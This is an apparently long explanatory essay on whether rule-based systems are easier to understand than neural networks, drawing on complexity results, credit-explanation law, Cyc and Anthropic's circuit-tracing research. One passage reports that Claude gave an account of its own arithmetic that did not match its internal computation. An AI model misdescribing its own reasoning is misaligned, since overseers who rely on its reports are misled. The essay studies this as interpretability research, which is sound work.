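For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Most researchers believe that none exists. In a coNP-complete problem, the hard part is ruling out every counterexample. Researchers expect Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems to stay hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem in one step. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions and are at least as hard as NP-complete ones.

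The structure of a decision tree explains its place in the table. To check a proposed reason for an approval, a computer goes through each path that ends in a refusal and confirms that the reason contradicts it. Finding the shortest reason is much harder, because the computer must choose the fewest facts that together contradict all those paths. One fact may contradict many paths, and the best choice depends on which facts are already in the set. A neural network has no such list of paths, so even checking one proposed reason can mean ruling out an enormous number of combinations of the other facts.

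Networks are never easier than trees or linear models in this comparison, and which of those two is easier depends on the question.

Overlapping rules can be harder to analyse than a tree. Suppose one rule approves employed people who own a car, and another approves employed people who do not. Employment alone is then a sufficient reason for approval, although neither rule shows this by itself. In general, deciding whether some facts guarantee approval by at least one of many overlapping rules is coNP-complete, as it is for a network. The trace still immediately gives one sufficient reason, the conditions of the rule that matched, but this reason may be much longer than necessary.

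Combining readable decision trees has a similar effect. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. A computer can quickly reduce a single tree's path to the facts the decision needs. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) reports that Izza and Marques-Silva proved in 2021 that doing the same for a forest is at least as hard as any NP problem. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that later researchers extended the hardness results on finding the shortest reasons to collections of trees.

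Finding a reason close to the shortest is also hard. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* found this for trees, and *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) found that in neural networks it is hard even to guarantee a reason within a factor of almost √n of the shortest, where n is the number of inputs (√n is 100 for 10,000 inputs).

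Reasons that apply to every case are harder to check than reasons for one decision. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that, even for a linear model, it is hard to check whether a set of factors settles the decision for every possible applicant. For one applicant, a lender can add up the weights of the factors in the set and see whether the remaining factors could reverse the result. To check every possible applicant, it must find out whether any combination of answers on the factors in the set brings the total close enough to the threshold for the remaining factors to matter. This can be as hard as finding out whether some of the numbers in a long list add up to a given total.

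These results are about the worst cases, and real trees like those of Audemard and colleagues are usually much easier. They are also about how hard it is for a computer to find a short reason, and a person can read that reason however long the search took. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational difficulty is the right measure of how well people can understand a model. The results do show that access to every rule does not guarantee that anyone can extract a short reason from them, or confirm that no shorter one exists.

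### A proof too long to read

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem with a computer-found proof that is an extreme example of a trace people can check but not comprehend. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. The problem is whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour.

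A child could follow the rules. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue. The number 5 also belongs to the triple 5, 12 and 13, so if 12 is blue, 13 must be red. The numbers up to 7,825 contain 9,472 such triples. Heule and his colleagues found a valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 and proved that none exists once 7,825 is included.

There are more than 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers. The researchers used symmetries and chains of forced colours to rule out huge groups of them at once, then split the remaining work into about a million parts. A supercomputer completed these in about two days on 800 processor cores. The proof took up 200 terabytes. Reading it nonstop at 25 characters a second would take about 250,000 years.

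A patient mathematician could confirm that almost any line of the proof follows from earlier ones. A fairly simple program can check them all, and other researchers later confirmed the result with a checker they had proved correct. There is little doubt that the theorem is true, but nobody can read the proof and learn why colouring first becomes impossible at 7,825.

It is much easier to check that the numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured than that the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. One can list a colouring and check it against each triple, but proving that none exists means excluding every possibility.

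The proof shows that a trace can be incomprehensible even if each of its steps is comprehensible. Expert systems' traces are usually much shorter than the proof, but they can still be too long for ordinary use. An early version of XCON took about a thousand steps on an average order, and reviewing them at one minute each would take about 17 hours. The experts who tested it instead checked whether the finished configurations were right, which was much quicker than following how the system reached them.

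### What the law asks for

Courts and regulators have had to decide how much of a system's reasoning people should be told. The leading European case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her creditworthiness too low. European data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

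An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought she should receive at least four things: the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would have received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. Together, these would have come close to a full trace of the calculation.

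The European court, by contrast, ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither would be a concise and intelligible explanation, according to the data protection blog datenschutz notizen. The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, and cannot use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation must enable her to "understand and challenge the automated decision".

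The judgment suggests doing this by telling people how far different data would have changed the result. The lender could tell the refused loan applicant how much more in savings, or how much smaller a loan, would have led to approval. That is more useful to her than the four steps of her trace, and it would not get longer as the rule base grew.

However, she could not check such an explanation herself without the rules. The court allowed for this when a company claims that its method is a trade secret. The company must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The full record is still useful, but mainly to specialists who can use it to check whether the short explanation is true.

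American credit rules also favour short explanations, but require less. A lender that refuses credit must give the main reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on refusal notices, advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, though it sets no fixed number. A lender that uses a scoring system can give as reasons the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average.

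The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It must name the real factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant cannot see what that has to do with credit. This is like citing MYCIN's tetracycline rule without mentioning the drug's effect on teeth, except that the applicant may not even learn whether a high or low value counted against them.

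A list of four reasons works well when a few factors dominate, but badly for the 51-of-100 points system. An applicant with 48 points lacks 52 factors, all equally important. A notice naming four of them would be accurate, but she could not tell from it that any three of the 52, including unlisted ones, would have got her the loan.

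## What makes neural networks harder to understand than large rule bases?

A computer could print every step a neural network takes to reach an output, just as an expert system can record every rule it uses. But a large language model has billions of parameters, while XCON had about 10,000 rules in 1988. Size alone may therefore explain much of why neural networks are harder to understand.

Søgaard, who argued that size is enough to make a model opaque, also examined four other properties that people blame for the opacity of networks. He tested each by adding it to a small model that people understand.

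### Four properties other than size

Networks calculate with continuous numbers, whereas many rules use true and false values. Søgaard does not think this makes networks opaque, because people can follow a small Naive Bayes model, which also uses continuous probabilities. He seems right, since the loan system described earlier takes in sums of money and percentages, and these do not make it hard to read.

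Networks are also nonlinear, so they do more than add up weighted factors. Most modern ones use units such as the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A tax that applies only to income above an allowance works similarly. Small decision trees are nonlinear too, and people understand them, so Søgaard concludes that nonlinearity alone does not make a system opaque. He attributes the difficulty of following a long series of ReLUs to its length.

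His test shows only how a property affects a small model. Nonlinearity may still make large models harder to understand as they grow, because it lets factors interact, so readers can no longer check them one at a time. But rules also interact, so nonlinearity cannot explain why networks are harder to understand than large rule bases.

A better explanation for why networks are harder to understand is that their internal parameters have no defined meaning. Søgaard objects that scientists routinely combine several quantities into one, as when they multiply volume by density to get mass. A small decision tree that used mass would still be transparent, and he sees a network's hidden units (those between input and output) as similar combinations.

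The example makes the test too easy, because people already have the concept of mass. A hidden unit might instead compute 0.8 times income minus 1.3 times debt plus 0.2 times age. Popowski and colleagues found that people had trouble predicting algorithms built on unfamiliar concepts. People can still apply a strange formula if they are given it, so Søgaard is probably right that one or two such units would not make a small model opaque. In a large model, though, people need familiar concepts to group details they cannot consider all at once. Training does not ensure that hidden units match familiar concepts, so people lose one of their main ways of understanding a large model.

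The last property is incremental training. A training program adjusts the parameters slightly after each small batch of examples, usually in random order, and a different order can produce a different network. Søgaard thinks this is enough to cause training-opacity even in a network with two parameters, since each may depend on millions of examples and their order. Incremental training does not cause inference-opacity. Parameters start as random numbers, so chance could in principle produce an exact copy of a trained network. The copy would have no training history to explain, but people would find its outputs just as hard to understand. *The Opacity of Descent*, a 2026 conference paper, also argues that researchers cannot foresee what kind of solution training will find and can only study it afterwards.

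### Rules have authors and purposes

The sociologist Jenna Burrell describes a mismatch between machine learning, which optimises over a very large number of dimensions, and the scale and style of human reasoning. She argues that a learning algorithm can be simple enough to understand almost completely, but that such a version is unlikely to be useful. Image classifiers show this mismatch, since a change too small for a person to notice can make a network badly misidentify a picture.

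The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes between not knowing how a trained network learned and not knowing what it learned. He considers the second problem special to deep learning, and illustrates it with particle physics. Physicists trained several kinds of program to recognise simulated collisions that had produced a new particle. Some programs received only basic measurements, such as the momentum of each particle. Others also received quantities that physicists calculate from these, such as the mass of a particle that had already decayed. The calculated quantities helped the older kinds of program a lot, but deep networks only modestly. The networks had apparently extracted most of the same information from the basic measurements, but none of their parameters was labelled "mass".

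Other physicists worked out what information a network used by removing one quantity at a time from the data. For one hypothetical particle, the network could no longer recognise the collisions without information about mass. For another, its predictions were no better than guesses only after the physicists had also removed information about the angles at which particles flew apart. They could run these tests because they already knew which quantities might matter, but they might not know what to remove in a search for something entirely new.

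Whoever writes a rule base has to supply its concepts at the start. The loan system contains the intermediate fact "the debt burden is high" because somebody thought it was relevant to lending, so readers do not need to discover it. Decision trees learned from data fall in between, since anyone can read their questions but nobody chose those questions for a reason. The difference Boge describes is therefore between written and learned systems more than between rules and networks.

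People also write rules for a purpose. If a risk manager wonders why Rule 4 of the loan system mentions six months of savings, she can ask the person who wrote it what the rule is for, and then tell whether it serves that purpose. Nobody chose the value of a particular weight in a network, and the weight has no purpose of its own. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, writes in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that its models learn their own strategies, which "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

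A complete record of training would not supply the missing reasons. If a network had a million parameters and trained on 100,000 batches of examples, the record would contain 100 billion small adjustments. The explanation for every one would be that the training program calculated that the adjustment should reduce the errors on that batch.

A rule base can fail to preserve the reasons for its rules. XCON's maintainers could not always tell what a rule was originally for, and MYCIN's rules left out their medical justifications. But most of those rules had been written for a reason, and Clancey could still ask the people who wrote MYCIN's rules what their reasons were.

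### How much do readable labels help?

The AI researcher John Wentworth argues that people overestimate how well they understand symbolic models. His example in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) is a diagram in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. A program that used the diagram would behave exactly the same if somebody replaced the labels with random strings, even though the diagram looks easy to interpret. The same mathematics could describe how room temperature and exercise affect sleep.

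The loan system has this property too, since its decisions would not change if a programmer replaced "equity is low" with "G17" in every rule. For Wentworth, interpreting a model means finding out what its parts correspond to in the world. Labelling a node "tree" in a symbolic model does not show that the node tracks trees, just as looking at an unlabelled neuron does not show whether it tracks them. He suggests that unlabelled networks may be safer in one respect, because people can see that they do not understand these networks.

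He is right that labels don't affect the calculation, but they are evidence of what the author intended, and readers can check whether they match the conditions. Rule 1 concludes that equity is low if the loan exceeds 80 percent of the value of the house. If the author had accidentally typed "is below" instead of "exceeds", a reader who knows what equity means would see that the condition contradicts the label and know how to correct it. If the label were "G17", the reader would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

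That check works because Rule 1 defines low equity in terms of other facts that people understand. The definitions eventually end in inputs such as income, and somebody outside the program has to make sure these are correct. MYCIN could not recognise an alcoholic and relied on a physician's answer. A network that finds trees in photographs has to get from pixels to trees without such help. Wentworth's objection is therefore strong against a symbolic program that interprets camera images, but weaker against one whose users type in facts. Expert systems are easier to read partly because people have already connected their inputs to the world.

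One reader who replied to Wentworth accepts his point about labels but thinks his title goes too far. The reader argues that a method that solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000, but that people can't interpret either method if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion. The reader would prefer the claim that systems based on logic or probability "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

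### Turning a network into rules

One way to find out how much the form of a system matters is to convert it into the other form. Suppose a small network decides on loans from two numbers. The first, *d*, is the applicant's debt payments as a percentage of income. The second, *m*, is the number of months of payments that her savings would cover. The network has two ReLU units:

A = max(0, *d* − 40)

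B = max(0, 6 − *m*)

The network refuses the loan if A + 2B is more than 10. The applicant from the earlier example has *d* = 45 and *m* = 3, so A is 5 and B is 3. The total is 11, so the network refuses her loan.

Each of the two units is either on or off, and an off unit outputs zero. In each of the four combinations, the network computes a single formula.

| Debt payments | Savings | A + 2B | Refuse if |
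|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent or less | Six months or more | 0 | Never |
| Over 40 percent | Six months or more | *d* − 40 | *d* > 50 |
| 40 percent or less | Under six months | 12 − 2*m* | *m* < 1 |
| Over 40 percent | Under six months | *d* − 2*m* − 28 | *d* − 2*m* > 38 |

The table is a decision tree that checks whether each unit is on and then applies the test in the last column. It gives the same decision as the network for every possible applicant. A third unit that used the outputs of A and B would add a different test to each of the four branches, because A and B contribute differently on each one. The tree could then have eight branches.

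*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every ReLU network in which signals travel only forward has an exactly equivalent decision tree. The difficulty is that the number of branches can double with each unit, as the number of possible cases does with each yes-or-no factor. But many branches may be impossible to reach. A hundred units could in theory produce 2¹⁰⁰ branches, but if the units are in a single layer and receive only two numbers, they divide the possible inputs into at most 5,051 regions, because each unit adds only one straight dividing line across a plane.

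*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that saves time by building only the branches that the training data use. Extrapolating from smaller networks, Monke and colleagues estimate that it would convert a network with 10,000 hidden units in 3 to 30 minutes. An earlier program that builds the full tree would need about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. The smaller tree needs extra branches whenever a new case switches on a combination of units that the training data did not. Monke and colleagues also warn that people may find the trees too complex to understand. The loan network's questions are readable because each unit uses one number, but a trained unit usually combines many inputs, so a typical question would be about a weighted sum of several facts.

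Some networks are much simpler than they look. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) describes a toy network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). It has two hidden units and 15 weights and other constants. The network adds the two units' outputs, subtracts 1, and classifies the tomato as ripe if the result is not negative. For a big red tomato, both units output 1, so the result is 1 and the tomato is classified as ripe. For a small red tomato or any yellow one, both units output 0 and the result is −1. The network is therefore equivalent to the rule that a tomato is ripe if it is red and not small.

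Slightly larger networks gave very different results. Lal and Mithal trained networks with nine hidden units on four public datasets and converted each into an exact list of the cases it would accept. They then shortened the lists by keeping only the rules that matched at least one training example.

| Dataset | Exact rules | Rules kept | Agreement with the network | Agreement where the network was wrong |
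|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admissions | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The short list for income seems to work well, since it drops 96 percent of the rules and still almost always agrees with the network. The list for cars is more worrying because it drops only 19 rules but reproduces barely half of the network's mistakes, the part an investigator would most want to explain.

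The exact income list is longer than XCON's rule base was in any available count, although the network is tiny for a neural network, with only nine factors, nine hidden units and 277 parameters. The list could probably be shorter, because the program considers factors in a fixed order and so splits some rules into several. Søgaard proposed that no small model is inference-opaque, and nobody has tested whether experts could understand this one. Still, the result is further evidence that a parameter count is a poor guide to which models are small enough to comprehend.

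Decision trees can also be converted into neural networks. *Editable XAI* (2026) describes a program that turns a user's decision tree into a network with a matching structure. A network can be far more compact than the tree it represents. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ endings, so twenty units can represent a tree with over a million. However, *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (2026) shows that networks with a single hidden layer and restricted weights cannot exactly reproduce a tree's abrupt jumps from one output to another, though matching the tree's final decisions is a separate, easier goal.

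These conversions show that writing a system as rules is not enough to make it comprehensible. The 12,802 rules have no author to question, no comments and no intermediate concepts such as "the debt burden is high". A maintainer would probably find them harder to work with than the same number of rules from XCON, even though every condition is about something familiar, such as education or working hours.

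### Are a language model's best abilities beyond rules?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, draws a much stronger contrast between networks and rules. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose people could fully explain a large language model. A set of human-readable rules would then describe its behaviour on every input.
2. That set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
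3. Forty years of experience have shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
4. So no such set of rules exists, and the abilities that make language models valuable are the ones that rules cannot capture.

Experience supports part of the third step. Builders of expert systems interviewed specialists and wrote down what they could, and the resulting systems never approached the range of a modern language model. But this experience covers only the rule sets that people managed to write, and the conclusion is about all possible rule sets. Lal and Mithal's income data provide a small counterexample to this kind of reasoning. An ordinary decision tree trained on the data was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 85.4 percent for the network. The 12,802 rules matched the network exactly, so they had the same advantage over the tree, although nobody could have written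 them from interviews.

Cheng expects this objection and replies that the obstacle is the structure of the knowledge, not its quantity. In the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text, Cook Ding is an extraordinarily skilled butcher. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has used, and so on. Cheng thinks separate if-then rules cannot, even in principle, express this kind of continuous dependence.

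Rules can represent smooth relationships if they contain formulas. In the last row of the loan network's table, for example, the savings an applicant needs rise smoothly with her debts. Curved relationships are harder, because a tree made of straight-line formulas can only approximate them, and a closer approximation takes more branches. Language models contain such curves, so the exact conversion for ReLU networks does not cover them. But language models accept inputs of limited length and run on computers that store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a finite table could list the output probabilities for every possible input. The obstacle is the table's size, which would make it impossible for anyone to build or read. Cheng concedes that a thick enough manual could in theory describe the butcher's skill.

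A weaker version of the argument is plausible if "human-readable" means that one person could comprehend the whole set of rules. Probably no such set describes a large language model. That would not show that every valuable ability is inexplicable, because people may be able to explain some of them without explaining the entire model. Cheng accepts that research into the inner workings of networks can provide this kind of local understanding.

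### Finding readable parts in a language model

Researchers looking inside language models rarely start with single neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They look for features, patterns of activity that they can match to a concept. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic's researchers published in 2025, describes a way to find features and follow their effects:

1. The researchers train a "replacement model" that imitates parts of the original but uses a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at any time.
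2. They label a feature by examining the passages of text that activate it most strongly.
3. For one prompt, they draw an attribution graph, which shows how the active features influence one another and the output.
4. They suppress or add features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

One of their prompts asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Texas led to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This is a reasonable response to Wentworth's demand for evidence that a label is correct, because the features appear in the right passages and also have the effect expected from their labels.

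The graphs can also show when a model's account of its own reasoning is wrong. When Claude added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. MYCIN's explanations came directly from its rules, so they could not be wrong in this way.

In 2025, the researchers used a replacement model with about 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models at the time. Their replacement models gave the same output as the original in only about half of cases. The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples came from these successes. According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation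 even on short, simple prompts, and a person needed several hours to understand a graph for a few dozen words.

An attribution graph is therefore a much less complete record than an expert system's trace. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "partially" reveal a model's steps. One reader who commented on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* admired the addition example and thought the research had found real things in the model, but was unsatisfied that many explanations still amounted to one cluster of features roughly correlating with a type of thing.

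Better methods may eventually give researchers a correct label for every feature and a complete graph for every prompt. They would then face the same problem as the maintainers of a large rule base, but on a much larger scale. Thirty million features is about 3,000 times the number of rules in XCON, and those features form about 450 trillion pairs that might interact. Checking one pair per second would take about 14 million years.

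People could still understand many individual outputs, since only a small share of the features is active on any given prompt and researchers can group similar ones. Predicting how a change to one feature would affect the model's answers to all other prompts would be much harder. Digital's engineers could divide XCON's rules among specialists because people already knew how to split the job of configuring a computer into subtasks. To divide up a language model, researchers would first have to find out whether its features form groups that affect one another only weakly.

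## Would a rule-based system as capable as a neural network be easier to understand?

XCON could configure a computer, but it could not summarise a contract or discuss a novel. Comparing its 10,000 rules with a language model's billions of parameters means comparing systems that differ in ability as well as form. It would be fairer to compare the language model with a rule base that could do everything it does. Nobody has built one, so people have had to argue about what it would contain.

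### Detail that comes from the world

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2025 that a rule-based system as capable as a neural network would also be inscrutable. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI and had objected to systems made of billions of inscrutable numbers. Byrnes asked whether the programmers of an alternative system would write facts such as "tires are usually black" into its code.

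If programmers wrote a rule by hand saying that tires are black, they would also have to write that there are many types of tire, that some are not black, and that black ones stop looking black when they get muddy. Doing the same for everything else in the world would make the code too long and complicated for anyone to understand. If they didn't write these rules by hand, they would have to write an algorithm that learns about tires by itself. People might understand that algorithm well, but they also understood the one that trained GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, without understanding how the trained model makes its decisions.

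Byrnes doubts that a different format would make the model easier to understand. If its 175 billion numbers were connections in a diagram of causes and effects, a typical line might read "node 484280985 connects to node 687664334 with weight 0.034", which is no more informative than an entry in a matrix. A much smaller model would be easier to read but could not hold enough knowledge. The average adult knows about 20,000 words, so a model with 175,000 numbers would have fewer than nine per word to store everything that person knows about the world.

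In the 2023 essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn also argues that large language models are hard to understand because of what they model, rather than because they are made of matrices. Researchers have worked out exactly how some small networks solve simple problems, but not what most of the parameters in large language models do. A system that predicts all human text has to represent anything people can write about, so 1a3orn is highly confident that any model that predicts text as well as today's networks will be very hard to interpret at first.

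1a3orn does not think it would have to stay hard to understand. The essay imagines an astronomer in 1600 who despairs of making sense of Tycho Brahe's vast tables of observations, from which Johannes Kepler later worked out his laws of planetary motion. But Kepler succeeded because a few laws can describe how the planets move, and facts about tires, contracts and novels probably do not follow from a few laws.

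Byrnes and 1a3orn make a strong case that such a system would be hard to comprehend as a whole. Their argument is weaker for single decisions, because a person can easily read the rule about muddy tires, however many other rules surround it. Comprehension also depends on which of Byrnes's two options the programmers choose. If they write the facts by hand, each line has an author and a chosen label, but if a program learns them, the result may have neither, even if it consists of rules. This happened when small networks were converted into thousands of anonymous rules.

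### A limit on short, complete explanations

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a theorem about how short an explanation can be. Their main inequality is:

E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[L|eₓ| + 2 log(L|eₓ| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

- E is the average over the cases the system meets, each with an input X and a suitable output Y.
- Q(Y|X) is the probability that the system produces Y when it receives X. The log perplexity, −log Q(Y|X), is zero if the system is certain to produce Y and rises as Y becomes less likely, so a good system has a low average.
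- eₓ is a completely faithful explanation of what the system does with X. Its length in characters is |eₓ|, and L is the largest number of bits that any character takes up.
- C(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that produces Y from X, known as conditional Kolmogorov complexity. Its average measures how complex the task is.
- c is a constant that does not depend on the system or the case.

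Ignoring small terms, the inequality means that the average log perplexity plus the average length of a complete explanation is at least the complexity of the task. Anyone with a complete explanation of how likely the system is to give each output can use it to encode Y in about −log Q(Y|X) bits. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces Y, so they cannot be much shorter than the shortest such program. If the system does a complex task well, the code is short, so the explanation has to be long.

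If no short program can produce a system's answers, no short explanation can fully account for them, whether the system is a neural network, a rule base or anything else a computer can run. For example, suppose the input is a list of a million yes-or-no questions about unrelated facts, and no program much shorter than a million bits can produce the answers. A system that reliably gets them all right has a log perplexity close to zero, and a complete explanation of its answers must contain about a million bits, or 143,000 characters at seven bits each. An explanation of the whole system must be at least about as long, because it also has to cover every other input.

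However, the answer to any one of the million questions is a single bit, so the inequality sets no useful minimum. The same is true of a decision to approve or refuse a loan. The theorem therefore does not rule out short explanations of single decisions, even when the system is too complex to describe briefly as a whole.

The theorem does not guarantee that those explanations will be useful. An explanation counts as completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of each output to any desired precision. "The system refuses this loan" would meet that standard for one applicant, although it gives her no reason. A sufficient reason or a list of her four steps would be more useful, but the theorem does not limit the length of either.

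Suzuki and Wang point out that complete explanations of some language models already exist, since anyone can download their code and parameters. A person who read English nonstop would take in about 4 billion bits a year. A model with a billion parameters, small by the standards of 2026, has 16 billion bits in a common format, so reading it would take four years. A shorter complete explanation might exist, but nobody can say how much shorter, because nobody can calculate the complexity of language. Suzuki and Wang only hypothesize that no short program could generate text as well as these models, based on how poorly computers generated text before large language models.

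They conclude that people should usually give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. How short an almost completely faithful explanation could be remains an open question, and for most practical purposes it is the more important one.

### How complex must a good predictor be?

One person who replied to Byrnes cited a theorem from Legg (2006), *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, as proof that only an equally complex system can predict complex things. Legg considers programs that read a sequence of ones and zeros and predict the next digit. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Legg proves that a program able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n.

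For any predictor, one can write a program that runs it and always outputs the opposite of its prediction, so the predictor gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong. The sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because the program that generates it is just the predictor plus a few extra lines. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, and only a complex one can predict all sequences up to a high level of complexity.

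This does not establish what the person replying to Byrnes wanted to show, because it concerns predictors that can learn every such sequence. Legg also shows that a trivial predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, if a sequence is a million random digits followed by endless zeros, a program that always predicts zero makes no mistakes after the first million digits.

Another of Legg's results weakens the argument further. A single short program can learn any sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to calculate, by trying all possible programs on the digits so far. After 100 digits this would take more than 10⁶⁰ steps, so it is useless in practice. But it means that the sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute, and that the theorem hardly applies to tires or loans. The short program better illustrates Byrnes's other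 point, because people could read all of it and still not know which pattern it had learned.

### Cyc and its tens of millions of statements

Doug Lenat attempted the task that Byrnes considers hopeless. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, report that Cyc had taken about 2,000 person-years and contained tens of millions of statements, nearly all of them general rules of thumb. Staff checked each statement and assigned it to the contexts in which it applied, out of about 10,000 named contexts. This let Cyc accept that there are Jedi in *Star Wars* and none in the real world.

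Lenat and Marcus argue that people can trust and check the reasoning of such a system, because it keeps a complete trace and records where each fact and rule came from. In their example, someone sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? The program needs six statements:

- a person's daughter is one of their children;
- people love their children;
- taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment;
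- people who see an event know who did what;
- people are happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant;
- people smile when something makes them happy.

The program assumes that the person is not smiling, combines the statements until it reaches a contradiction, and concludes that the person is smiling. Anyone can follow the argument and object to a step, no matter how many other statements Cyc contains.

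Lenat's team also found that a hand-written system needs less detail than Byrnes's example suggests. Cyc has to be able to infer that no moose is a mouse. Stating this separately for every pair among the 10,000 most common types of living thing would take about a hundred million statements. Instead, the team gave Cyc the standard biological classification and one rule: if neither of two groups is part of the other, assume that they have no members in common. A person can understand that rule and predict all hundred million answers from it. Rules like this work well where people have already organised a subject, but the exceptions about tires would still have to be written separately.

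The traces are more complicated when statements conflict. In another of the paper's examples, most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc finds an argument for each language and selects the Basque one because it is more specific. To understand the answer, a reader needs both arguments and the reason Cyc rejected the Spanish one.

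Long chains of rules of thumb can also go wrong even when every step is reasonable. Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step were right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, all hundred would be right only 37 percent of the time. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge the danger and suggest using language models and logic to check each other.

In the early 2000s, the American company Vulcan tested how readable Cyc's explanations were. Three teams, one of them from Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, built systems to answer exam questions on 70 pages of college-level chemistry. Three chemistry professors marked the answers and explanations separately. They rarely found errors in the explanations from Cycorp's system, but rated those explanations the hardest to understand. Some ran to more than 16 pages and buried the main principle under trivial steps, such as every operation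 in a calculation. One professor said that no question needed more than half a page of reasoning.

The team from SRI International, a research institute, got the best marks for explanations. Its engineers had written templates that determined which steps to show and how to word them. Cycorp later improved how its software filtered out trivial steps. The test is good evidence that even experts don't find a correct trace from a large knowledge base useful until it has been edited. Cycorp's system had about a hundred times as much knowledge as the others, but this gave it no measurable benefit on the exam.

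The main criticism of Cyc is that it never became capable enough to settle the question. In *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Yuxi Liu concludes that the project failed. Lenat had predicted that Cyc would start learning by reading once it had enough hand-written knowledge, but it had not done so after about 30 million statements and $200 million. Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough, and that Cyc was worse at conversation than the chatbots of 2023.

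Outsiders could not easily examine Cyc either. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes its reception outside the company as lukewarm, possibly because it was a closed system. Publishing Cyc would not make the whole system comprehensible. Reading its 30 million statements at ten seconds each would take nine and a half years nonstop, and readers would also need to understand more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs. Lenat's team added these programs because the general reasoning method was too slow. By the time the team turned that method off, it had timed out on over a million queries in a row.

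Cyc therefore supports both sides. It shows that people can follow individual arguments drawn from an enormous rule base if someone makes them concise. But even that rule base contained too little knowledge to match a neural network, as Byrnes would have expected.

### Proving a few things about a system nobody fully understands

Several people who replied to Byrnes thought he was asking for too much. They argued that people do not need to understand everything a system knows if they can be sure of a few important properties.

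One commenter compared this to computer security. Programmers who want secure software restrict how they write it from the start, for example by using a language in which certain errors cannot occur. It is much harder to prove that a finished program from the internet is safe. The commenter illustrated the difficulty with the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The procedure is simple, but when the commenter was writing in 2025, nobody had proved the conjecture despite decades of work. The commenter advised building systems by methods that never produce such problems.

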